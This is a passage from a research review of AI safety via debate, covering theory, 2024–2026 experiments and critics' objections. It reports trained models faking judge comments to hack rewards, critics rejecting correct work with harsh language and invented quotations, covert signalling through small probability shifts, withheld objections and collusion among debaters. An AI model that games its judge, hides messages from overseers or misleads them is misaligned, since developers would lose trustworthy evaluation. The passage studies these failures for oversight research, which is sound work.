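Experiments may also overstate how well humans will judge future models, because humans' knowledge advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They reported in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that the human evaluators had knowledge the models lacked, which had probably contributed to the good results.

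Human judgement is also expensive. *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, works out how little of a debate a judge has to read. As in the simplest doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob disputes one. The judge reads the location Bob gives, then checks the result of that step against its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most

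log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. The paper proves that for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input.

Its conclusion gives a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum for a problem in which every bit of the input matters, but harder problems can take more. If the judge's own checking procedure would take a million cubed steps, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the transcript.

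These bits are not human judgements. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a known logical rule, and it leaves open how many questions about human values a debate would need. The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved counts human judgements, so the two results do not conflict.

### Choosing among correct answers

A model can cause harm without ever giving a wrong answer. Many tasks have many good solutions, and Pfau and Irving (2025) worry in *Unexploitable search* that a misaligned model could choose among them to serve a hidden aim. For example, a programming assistant might write code that works but always choose the version that makes a later attack slightly easier. Debates about whether the code is correct would not reveal the pattern.

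They propose a game that makes such choices unpredictable:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the test.
3. If the test does not flag her output, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well.

If Alice favours one of the high-scoring outputs, Bob can choose a test that flags it. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is therefore to pick at random from all of them. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful output has a harmless one near it that scores about as well, in which case at least half of her outputs are harmless.

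One commenter objected that half is far too low and that the game could push a well-behaved model into producing harmful outputs. The reply was that the game could still stop a model from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks. For example, if an attack needed 20 outputs that all served that aim, and each had an even chance of doing so, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. If one harmful output were enough, the game would offer little protection. The authors did not know whether their result would hold under realistic limits on computing power, and suggested testing the game on models that others had trained to write insecure code.

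*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) finds a similar freedom in debate itself. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. An honest debater can prove that it is while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but the judge also forms a view about the cause, which nobody had asked about.

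The paper analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at each step. She can signal a hidden message by shifting all her probabilities slightly up or down. Even for the tasks least sensitive to error, she can shift them by at most about 0.04 percentage points with little effect on her chance of winning against an honest Bob. Each step reveals almost nothing about the message, but the information accumulates, and with a shift this small it would take millions of steps to reveal the message.

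Bob can partly remedy this by challenging the average error over many steps. With 10,000 steps, this catches a shift 100 times smaller than checking a single step would. An honest Alice still wins at least three debates in five, while an Alice who keeps up a shift that the check can detect wins at most one in 150. The remedy gives the judge more to check and works only against this strategy. If Alice shifted some probabilities up and others down in a prearranged pattern, the average error could stay near zero. The theorems concern how much hidden information a debate can carry, and do not show that judges would notice it or that it would do harm.

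### The Alignment Project

In the summer of 2025 UK AISI began offering outside researchers grants to work on such problems through the Alignment Project, which it described as a fund of over £15 million with backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Applications opened on 30 July for grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Many of the suggested questions concerned debate. UK AISI explained that its staff had worked most on that area, and that the amount of detail it gave on a subject did not indicate how important it considered that subject.

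UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* contains most of the mathematical questions about debate. The experimental questions are mainly in UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* and *Cognitive Science*. The table matches some of these questions to the safety case's assumptions.

| Assumption | Question for theorists | Question for experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Training can reach an honest equilibrium | Can the estimator manage with less extra computing power? | Does prover-estimator debate work with real language models? |
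| Exploration guarantee | Can a protocol stop debaters from withholding their best answers? | Which methods detect a model deliberately trained to hold back? |
| No obfuscated arguments | Can several pieces of evidence make an unstable argument stable? | How much do small changes in the inputs alter the result? |
| Good human input | Can the estimator block questions that exploit a shared bias? | Do judges do better with more time, or after discussion? |
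| Low-stakes setting | Can anyone prove that a model is not exploiting its choice among good answers? | Can a simple test reveal such exploitation? |

The fund also invited work that would change the assumptions. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes the question of how debate would change if a debater knew it was in training and wanted to avoid being modified. UK AISI also suggests replacing correctness with a weaker definition of honesty, under which a model has to give its best guess. Roughly, a model would count as honest if no efficient method available to it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Proofs might then need less stability and less computing power, and could cover questions that nobody can answer with certainty.

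Another question on the list is how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the safety case's four authors, wrote that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence and so may not work for research that is hard to supervise. They expected the problem to be worse when AIs do the research than when humans do, since copies of a model share training data and may make the same mistakes.

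The safety case's final check is vulnerable to this problem because it relies on several debates about the same paper. If each of ten debates misses a flaw one time in ten, all ten will miss it in one paper in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but in one paper in ten if they all share the same blind spot.

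## Experiments with AI debaters, 2023–2026

An experiment with AI debaters can show that the judge's verdicts become more accurate, that a model trained by debate gives better answers, or that the debaters argue honestly. One of these can improve while another gets worse, and different assumptions behind debate depend on different results. The assumption about judges concerns the accuracy of verdicts, while the 2018 hope that both debaters tell the truth in every equilibrium concerns the debaters' behaviour. If a developer uses debate only for training and then discards the opponent, better answers may be enough. The 2025 safety case needs good verdicts as well as good answers, because the developer continues the debates during deployment and uses them to decide which research papers to accept.

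### Hidden texts and weak baselines, 2024

The experiments of 2024 mostly measured the accuracy of judges' verdicts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo argued about stories that the judge could not read. AI judges picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time with debate, 54 per cent with consultancy and 48 per cent without help. Human judges were right 88, 78 and 60 per cent of the time. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. These results support the central claim, at least for judges who lack information.

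Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they studied, but it had little or no advantage over unaided judging when no information was hidden from the judge. They called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, and found that the judge was equally convinced whether that choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong choices.

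Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether training debaters to win would help the judge, after an attempt in 2023 had produced no significant gain. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on debates about hidden stories, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time with debate, 68 per cent with consultancy, and 75 per cent when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from showing the judge both sides, and rebuttal added little.

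### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to judges who can see everything but reason less well than the debaters. A stronger model proposes a solution, another copy of that model acts as critic and may agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Their baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, and a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics.

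The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. If 61 per cent of solutions were correct, a judge that approved all of them would be 61 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
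| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

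Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Part of that lead arose because consultancy hurt judges' performance. In mathematics, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. Debate improved on the solution alone by more than one point in only four rows.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above a capability threshold, much as Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019. They found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge had to check the critic's objections. The judges that gained nothing on programming tended to summarise the objections instead. The threshold does not seem to depend on the judge's ability to solve the problems by itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles alone and gained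 a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59 per cent of the programming problems and gained nothing. With so few pairings, this account of the threshold is still a hypothesis.

Even the judges that gained relied heavily on the critic. On programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a judge this dependent on its critic would do badly if training taught the critic to mislead, but this experiment involved no training. The critic also had no reason to mislead, since it could agree with the proposer. A reader objected that the method was really a grader with extra help. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they also wanted to train models on zero-sum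 debates.

Carro and colleagues did assign opposite sides, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both, and the effect of debate also varied widely among their AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48 per cent. When the researchers told judges to hold a false belief about the subject, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13 to 8 per cent. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Developers who replace human judges with cheaper models therefore cannot assume that results with people will carry over.

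### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training gives a debater thousands of chances to discover what the judge rewards. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated this without training by using best-of-*N* sampling, which generates *N* attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The experiment tested whether a proposer optimized to win still gives right answers, and whether the critic has to improve along with the proposer.

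For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers could then calculate the effect of different amounts of selection from the same material. If they draw *n* times from 50 solutions, the solution with rank *r*, counting up from the worst, wins with probability

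(*r*/50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/50)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The solution the judge likes best has a 2 per cent chance of selection with one draw and about 18 per cent with ten.

Without a critic, the proposer hacked the judge on programming problems, with stronger selection making its solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further. On programming and visual puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think in. But on formal mathematical proofs, replies lowered accuracy and extra thinking worked better.

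Selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. If this result holds, developers may need only a fixed critic, not the competition between two improving debaters that the 2018 proposal relied on. Arcadia Alignment considered the question open, because its main experiment had only 28 questions and the method could not detect small effects. Best-of-*N* also cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on thousands of others. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that a fixed critic is not enough, since it did no better than no critic.

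### A critic that learned to reject correct work

Two projects in the summer of 2026 used reinforcement learning on debates about mathematics to test whether training leads debaters to play honestly and whether the judge stays reliable as they improve. In July, a small team reported early results from debates in which Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. In the longer version of the game, the proposer could reply to the critic, but the critic spoke last. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

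The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. With the Llama judge, its progress fell between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model rewarded directly for correct answers. In the longer game, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first called a solution correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

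The team blamed the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. It suggested penalising the critic for objections that the proposer could show were spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. When Qwen3-30B also served as a stronger judge, the critic still learned the same behaviour, but more gradually.

These results were preliminary and came from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why the team weakened the model by limiting its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words).

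### Google DeepMind's training runs

In August, Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training reduced reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, and the other, Bob, argued that it was wrong. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training, judged whether the final answer was correct. In the baseline, the same judge graded Alice's solution without hearing from Bob.

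Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 74.7 per cent with debate. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that model. The paper puts more weight on what happened after the peak, when accuracy fell in the baseline but stayed nearly as high with debate. On tasks where nobody knows the answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that is only briefly as accurate.

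In the baseline, Alice learned to fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice did not learn to fake comments, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Bob behaved less well. He often found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Under one version of the prompt, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward came from rejections.

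To get these results, the team had to limit Bob's visible criticism to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be the normal outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The limit also has a drawback, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

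The team also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she used part of her reply to accuse Bob in capital letters, but her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the ordinary judge and no reply. An extra round can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness.

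In another test, which bears directly on the central claim, the team rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not that favoured Alice. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when he acted as a judge, but he was slow to learn how to convince the other judge. The team suspects that the other judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy.

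The results on training were more encouraging. When the team matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, it saw no clear sign of the cycles feared in the 2018 paper. In a further test, which they called mild, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and she soon learned during training to ignore the instruction. This result provides no exploration guarantee, and experiments outside debate suggest that capable models could learn to hold back during training.

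The judge in these runs was not much weaker than the model it supervised. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself, while Alice peaked at 75 per cent. It also had to rule only on whether the final answer was correct. A flaw in the reasoning does not prove the answer wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the whole problem. Neither of the summer's projects tested whether narrowing the dispute to one small step would remove that need.

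### Why answers can improve while the critic misleads

The two projects emphasised different kinds of judge hacking. DeepMind mainly reports that Alice became less able to get wrong answers accepted, while the July team warns that the critic became better at getting right answers rejected. Both happened to some extent in both projects, since DeepMind's Bob also hacked the judge when the judge was weak or when he had no word limit.

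A proposer can learn from a harsh judge as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of solutions are right. At first, the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so 84 per cent of its verdicts are correct. The critic then learns to make forceful but empty objections, and the judge accepts only 20 per cent of the right solutions and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 35 per cent of its verdicts are now correct, but a right solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one.

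The July project rewarded each solution relative to the average for other attempts at the same problem. The proposer can therefore still learn to be right when the critic lowers every score, though the signal weakens as the difference between the scores of right and wrong solutions shrinks. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the difference disappears and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This may be why DeepMind's word limit mattered so much. The July team set no such limit, but its judge apparently still favoured right solutions enough to guide the proposer.

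Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind accept a dishonest critic in principle. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence lawyer who argues his case whether or not his client is guilty. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie if this makes that answer better. They were still unhappy with Bob's shouting, because a critic that can win that way has less reason to look for subtle errors.

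Their position is reasonable if developers use debate only for training, but it means giving up the 2018 hope that both debaters would be honest. It also fits poorly with the 2025 safety case, because a critic that objects to everything does not help developers decide which papers to reject. Alice and Bob are also the same model with different prompts, so developers would deploy a model that has practised misleading a judge. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether this practice affects the model's behaviour elsewhere, and they name deception as a subject for future work.

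*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* reports "debate hacking" both in discussions among AI agents that compete and in discussions among agents that seek consensus, so making the debaters cooperate may not solve the problem.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In June 2026, Guan and Hou reported in *When Debate Fails* that they had tried to train prover-estimator debaters, which tests whether training can find the strategies that should exist according to the theory. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. Larger commercial models checked the final subclaims. According to the paper's abstract, the debaters settled into "degenerate strategies", some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses.

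The detailed results suggest that the debaters hardly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover barely differed from the original model, and its average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate after training, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability near 50 per cent, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

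Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate, but they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn. Their experiment cannot establish that cause, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for just 120 rounds took four days. They also trained the estimator to match the checkers' labels instead of making it lose whatever the prover gained, so they did not fully test the incentives in the theorem. Their study does show that an honest equilibrium in theory does not guarantee a usable training signal. They recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then letting it compete with the prover.

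### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and debate may work differently on questions about values. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that their success with hidden stories might not extend to political, ethical or ideologically charged issues. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones when no objective answer exists.

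For tasks without known correct answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and using a more powerful model's verdicts as the answers. This would show whether debate helps a weak judge agree with a stronger one, but if the two shared a bias, their agreement on a wrong answer would count as success.

Human judges have biases too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) classified the reasons people gave for their verdicts on debates about a set of stories. Judges seemed more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete details, though the sample was small. Disputes about values may offer few such details. No type of reasoning protected judges from the biases studied.

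## The objection that the assumptions carry the whole burden

The proofs and experiments on debate all depend on conditions, such as an unbiased judge or an argument that survives small errors. Some critics suspect that these conditions contain the whole difficulty of alignment. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Debate produces honest answers only if certain conditions hold.
2. Each condition is about as hard to secure as alignment itself.
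3. Debate therefore moves the problem without making it smaller.

This argument combines points from several critics, none of whom makes all of it. The dispute is about its second step, because proponents accept the first. Most of the conditions come from their own lists, and in 2025 Buhl and colleagues presented debate as a way to solve only "part of the alignment problem".

The critics need only one condition to be as hard to meet as alignment, because debate needs all its conditions at once. Such a condition would stop debate from solving the whole problem, but debate could still be useful. Other training methods might need the same condition and others too, in which case debate would leave developers with less to do.

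### Where the objection comes from

In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) called debate probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research. Much of the objection appeared in the replies to his essay.

Charlie Steiner came closest to making the whole objection. Ngo had compared debate to Go, in which one game between strong players is good evidence about the games they did not play. Steiner answered that this is true of Go because everyone knows the rules and how to score it. A debate on a moral question is similar only if people reliably recognise good moral arguments. If their judgement has weaknesses, the debaters will find them while searching for winning arguments. Developers could try to repair the weaknesses, for instance by giving judges computer assistants, but then, Steiner wrote, "it's the patching process that's doing all the alignment work", because the repairs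 would already be bringing people's behaviour into line with what those people would want on reflection.

Steiner was less sure about other subjects. Another reader suggested training debaters on physics and mathematics, then asking them for a provably safe way to align AI. Steiner replied that defining "aligned" is itself a moral question. If people had already written the definition, debaters could argue about whether a particular AI met it. Steiner didn't know whether that would work, and thought it depended on how badly people judge arguments.

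Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that alignment is extremely hard, questioned human judgement more generally. He imagined an AI that writes sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved to deal with human persuaders, so he expected it to fail against an AI that searches much harder for persuasive sentences.

He illustrated this with an example in which a sentence's rating is the sum of its true value and an error. Both follow a bell curve, and the error has ten times the variance of the value. On average, a sentence rated 11 points above the mean is then only 1 point better than the mean, and the other 10 points are error. Choosing the highest-rated sentence still helps a little here. The problem is worse if errors are much larger for some kinds of sentence, because a wider search is more likely to find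 those sentences.

Yudkowsky's example has no opponent to point out errors, and the person rates whole sentences on any subject. A reader replied that this kind of failure seemed unlikely if the AI could submit only single steps of a mathematical proof and the person judged each step without seeing the others. A harder theorem needs more steps, but not necessarily harder ones. Debate could work on other subjects if researchers found a way to divide arguments into steps that a person can judge separately.

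Other critics doubt that most subjects divide so neatly. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve can hire a lawyer who knows the law, but together they may still write a worse contract than an owner who knows both. On this view, a single important question that people cannot break into parts might be enough to make a plan for aligning AI fail.

Yudkowsky had also criticised iterated amplification, in which AI systems imitate people, because he thought imitating people exactly was harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that copied a Go master's style well enough to fool a scholar would be harder to build than one that beat the master. Debate relies less on imitation, because the debaters only have to win. But if a model stands in for the human judge, it has to predict how people would rule on arguments that may be unlike any they have judged before.

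### A formal version

Kovařík and Carey asked which debates work instead of whether debate works. In their framework, both debaters see the true state of the world and choose their answers at the same time. They then argue in turn, and the judge may run one experiment before awarding the scores. The designer controls the question, the rules and the rewards. A debate is ε-truth-promoting if the winning answer is within ε of the truth whenever both sides play optimally.

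Even in their simplest model, where debaters can only reveal true facts, a dishonest debater can win by stalling. Suppose the question is whether a new drug is safe, and it is. The dishonest debater points out that one of the laboratories in the trial lost its licence. This is true but harmless, because the laboratory lost its licence after the trial and a second laboratory had repeated its tests. The honest debater needs two turns to explain that. If each side has five turns and the dishonest debater raises three such objections, the honest debater would need six turns to answer them all. At least one objection therefore goes unanswered, and the judge wrongly concludes that the drug is unsafe.

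This failure depends on the number of turns and on how many misleading facts there are about the question. Developers could reduce it by allowing longer debates. Kovařík and Carey also mention letting the judge ignore suspicious or uninformative debates, which would leave some questions unanswered instead of answered wrongly.

In the model, people can sometimes also work out how wrong the verdict might be. Suppose at most 30 facts bear on the question, each is independent evidence, and each debater has revealed its ten strongest, strongest first. If neither debater's tenth fact changed the odds by more than 10 per cent, the ten facts still hidden can change them by a factor of at most 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. A judge who puts the odds at 20 to 1 would therefore still put them above 7 to 1 after hearing everything. To use this result, developers have to know that the facts are independent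 and that no more than 30 of them matter. These conditions are demanding, but they concern the evidence, not the AI's values.

### Keeping the debaters opposed

The guarantees also require the debaters to have opposite interests. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), Kovařík warned that well-meant changes to the rewards could violate this condition. One such change is penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate, a rule that might well improve a discussion between people.

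Suppose a debater with an even chance of winning notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal. The flaw is hard to explain, so pointing it out has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. If the judge follows the explanation, the debater's chance of winning rises to 55 per cent. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so staying silent is worth 0 on average. If a confused judge declares a draw, pointing out the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.09. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, pointing it out is worth 0.09 − 0.1, or −0.01, so the debater does better to stay silent and the judge never hears about the flaw.

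A reader objected that opposite rewards don't guarantee opposite goals. Training might give the two debaters slightly different goals that both fit the rewards, and they could cooperate to reach an outcome that suits them both. Kovařík agreed that even enemies can cooperate if their beliefs differ. For example, if one person thinks an object is chocolate and their enemy thinks it is poison, both want the first person to eat it. Kovařík had assumed that the debaters were copies of one model, which would rule out most of these cases.

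His answer to the wider worry was to separate three tasks:

- Make sure that the debaters use only words to win and have no other ultimate goal.
- Make sure that they compete to convince the judge, without colluding or manipulating.
- Make sure that the answers which convince the judge are safe and useful.

Kovařík thought that an opponent could help with competition and the quality of answers, but that developers should not rely on it to give the debaters the right goal. He argued that this problem is not specific to debate, because any advanced AI presents it. This is a substantial concession to the critics, since ensuring that an AI has only the goals its developers intend is a large part of alignment.

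### The case for debate

Ngo's essay defends debate mainly by lowering the standard it has to meet. He argues that to prevent a catastrophe, debate only has to be accurate enough to detect catastrophes, which should be easier than settling every subtle question. He also thought the OpenAI team's goal of revealing everything a model knows was unrealistic, because much human knowledge is hard to put into words even when an expert is trying to help. Debate would be useful if it reliably revealed part of what a model knows. For example, an AI that only answered questions could help people work out how to align AI systems that act in the world.

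He was not too discouraged by obfuscated arguments either, because the 2020 physics problems were so counterintuitive that they sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics, and a few weeks of practice might enable experts to refute the misleading arguments. He also wanted debaters to make testable predictions. Outside mathematics, he wrote, people had gained little knowledge from thousands of years of argument until they began testing predictions as well. He expected this to help most where safety is at stake, because harmful actions have observable consequences. But testing a prediction that an action will be catastrophic may mean letting the catastrophe happen.

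Another reply is that researchers can work on the conditions one at a time. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues weakened the 2018 requirement for unlimited computing power without first solving the problem of biased judges.

However, dividing a problem can make it harder. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that this happens when alignment is split into finding the right objective and getting a model to pursue it exactly. The essay points out that people did not acquire their values by learning to satisfy a grading procedure precisely, so requiring this of an AI may be both unnecessary and very difficult. Debate mostly belongs to the search for the right objective, so its proponents still have to show that getting a model to pursue that objective is manageable.

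Proponents also say that if some of the conditions don't hold, the outcome is still safe, because the system gives no answer that people would trust. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described the hope that people would rely on an answer only after they fully understood why it was correct. "We're not deferring much to the model itself," he said. The strength of this safeguard depends on whether people can tell when they have understood something, and a persuasive false argument can also leave them feeling that they understand.

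### The five conditions

The second step of the objection treats all the conditions alike. But they can differ in whether they are weaker than alignment, whether people can check them without already trusting the AI, and whether their failure leaves the system with no usable answer or lets a lie succeed.

| Condition | Weaker than alignment? | Can people check it without trusting the AI? | Result of failure |
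|---|---|---|---|
| Judges are reliable on small claims | Yes for many factual questions, perhaps not for moral ones | Partly, where they know the answers | A successful lie |
| Honest play wins | Yes | Partly, by proof and by trying to beat the rules | Either |
| The honest debater can do the computation | Yes | Partly, by proof | No answer, if the judge rejects doubtful arguments |
| Training leads to honest play | Unclear | Hardly at all at present | Often a successful lie |
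| The model behaves well once deployed | No, except where the stakes are low | The setting more easily than the model | Harm, possibly unnoticed |

In debate, people judge small claims, whereas in ordinary training from human feedback they judge whole answers. If people are better at judging small claims, debate reduces the problem of judges' errors. Steiner's objection is much stronger for moral questions, since correcting a judge's moral errors requires some account of what the judge ought to value. Trial debates can measure errors on questions with known answers, but not how judges would fare against a persuader more skilful than any yet tested. If most judges share a bias, a lie that exploits it looks like any other winning answer. Judge hacking in experiments shows that training can find such weaknesses.

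Whether honesty wins depends on the rules and the question, and Kovařík and Carey's results show that people can sometimes settle this by proof. Running the same debate twice, with the speaking order reversed, can also expose a bad debate. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if the judge ends at 30 per cent in one order and 70 per cent in the other, optimal play can produce an answer that is wrong by at least 20 points. But similar results in both orders don't show that the verdict is right. In their example of a five-round debate about a true claim with ten conditions, the judge is equally wrong whoever speaks first.

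The objection overreaches most clearly on the assumptions about computation. Assuming a limit on how long or fragile an argument may be is much weaker than assuming alignment, and theorists have made real progress on it. Proofs cannot show how many important questions have suitable arguments, so researchers have to find that out by experiment. If a question has none, a cautious judge can decline to accept any answer. If the stability assumption fails, the effect is the same, provided the estimator plays well and the judge is sound.

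Declining to answer is safe only if developers accept going without the answer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the "safety tax", which is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some of its performance. The more they have to give up, the more reason they have to go ahead without the safeguard. A developer whose debate system often gave no answer might turn to a less safe system that always gave one.

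If a debater withholds an objection that would have exposed a lie, the debater who lied wins and training rewards the lie. An exploration guarantee is meant to prevent this. It is a weaker requirement than proof that a model has no hidden aims, but nobody has a robust way to obtain one, and the most direct checks need a second model that developers already trust.

Some critics argue that any debater that plans well enough to be useful would also plan to take control of the judging. If that is right, ensuring that debaters try to win only by argument is as hard as alignment. Others think a system could, like a person on a debating team, try hard to win by argument and never consider anything outside the debate. Neither side has shown which kind of system debate training would produce.

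The objection is strongest for deployment, because getting a model to keep behaving well in new situations is a large part of alignment, and debate offers no general solution. Ngo was not convinced that debate could remove unsafe goals a model had acquired in earlier training, though he thought no other technique could either. Dung and Mai add that debate assumes a model learns its capabilities and its alignment in the same process. In today's standard method, a model learns most of its capabilities before alignment training begins.

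The low-stakes setting weakens this condition by moving part of the burden from the model to its surroundings. In this case the move makes the problem smaller, because people can inspect a datacentre's outside connections much more easily than a model's goals. This holds only where the stakes really are low.

### Burdens that other methods share

A difficult condition counts less against debate if the alternatives also need it. Dung and Mai distinguish failures that affect one family of methods from failures that affect many. Their example of a failure specific to debate is that people might be no easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods. A sudden jump in AI capabilities, by contrast, could defeat several methods at once.

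Debate shares many of its training and deployment difficulties with other methods. A model trained on ordinary human ratings could also hold back during training or behave differently afterwards, so these problems give developers little reason to prefer ordinary ratings to debate. They do limit debate's value as a backup. Developers combine methods in the hope that one will work when another fails, and debate won't help if the same hidden goal in a model causes all of them to fail.

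### What counts as progress

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky thought that getting an AI's internal goals to turn out as planned was "at least 90% of the difficulty", even leaving aside whether human ratings were a good target. Ngo replied that he thought he agreed with all of Yudkowsky's argument about ratings, and that debate "eventually fails at some point". He valued debate because it might let people evaluate more complex arguments before it failed.

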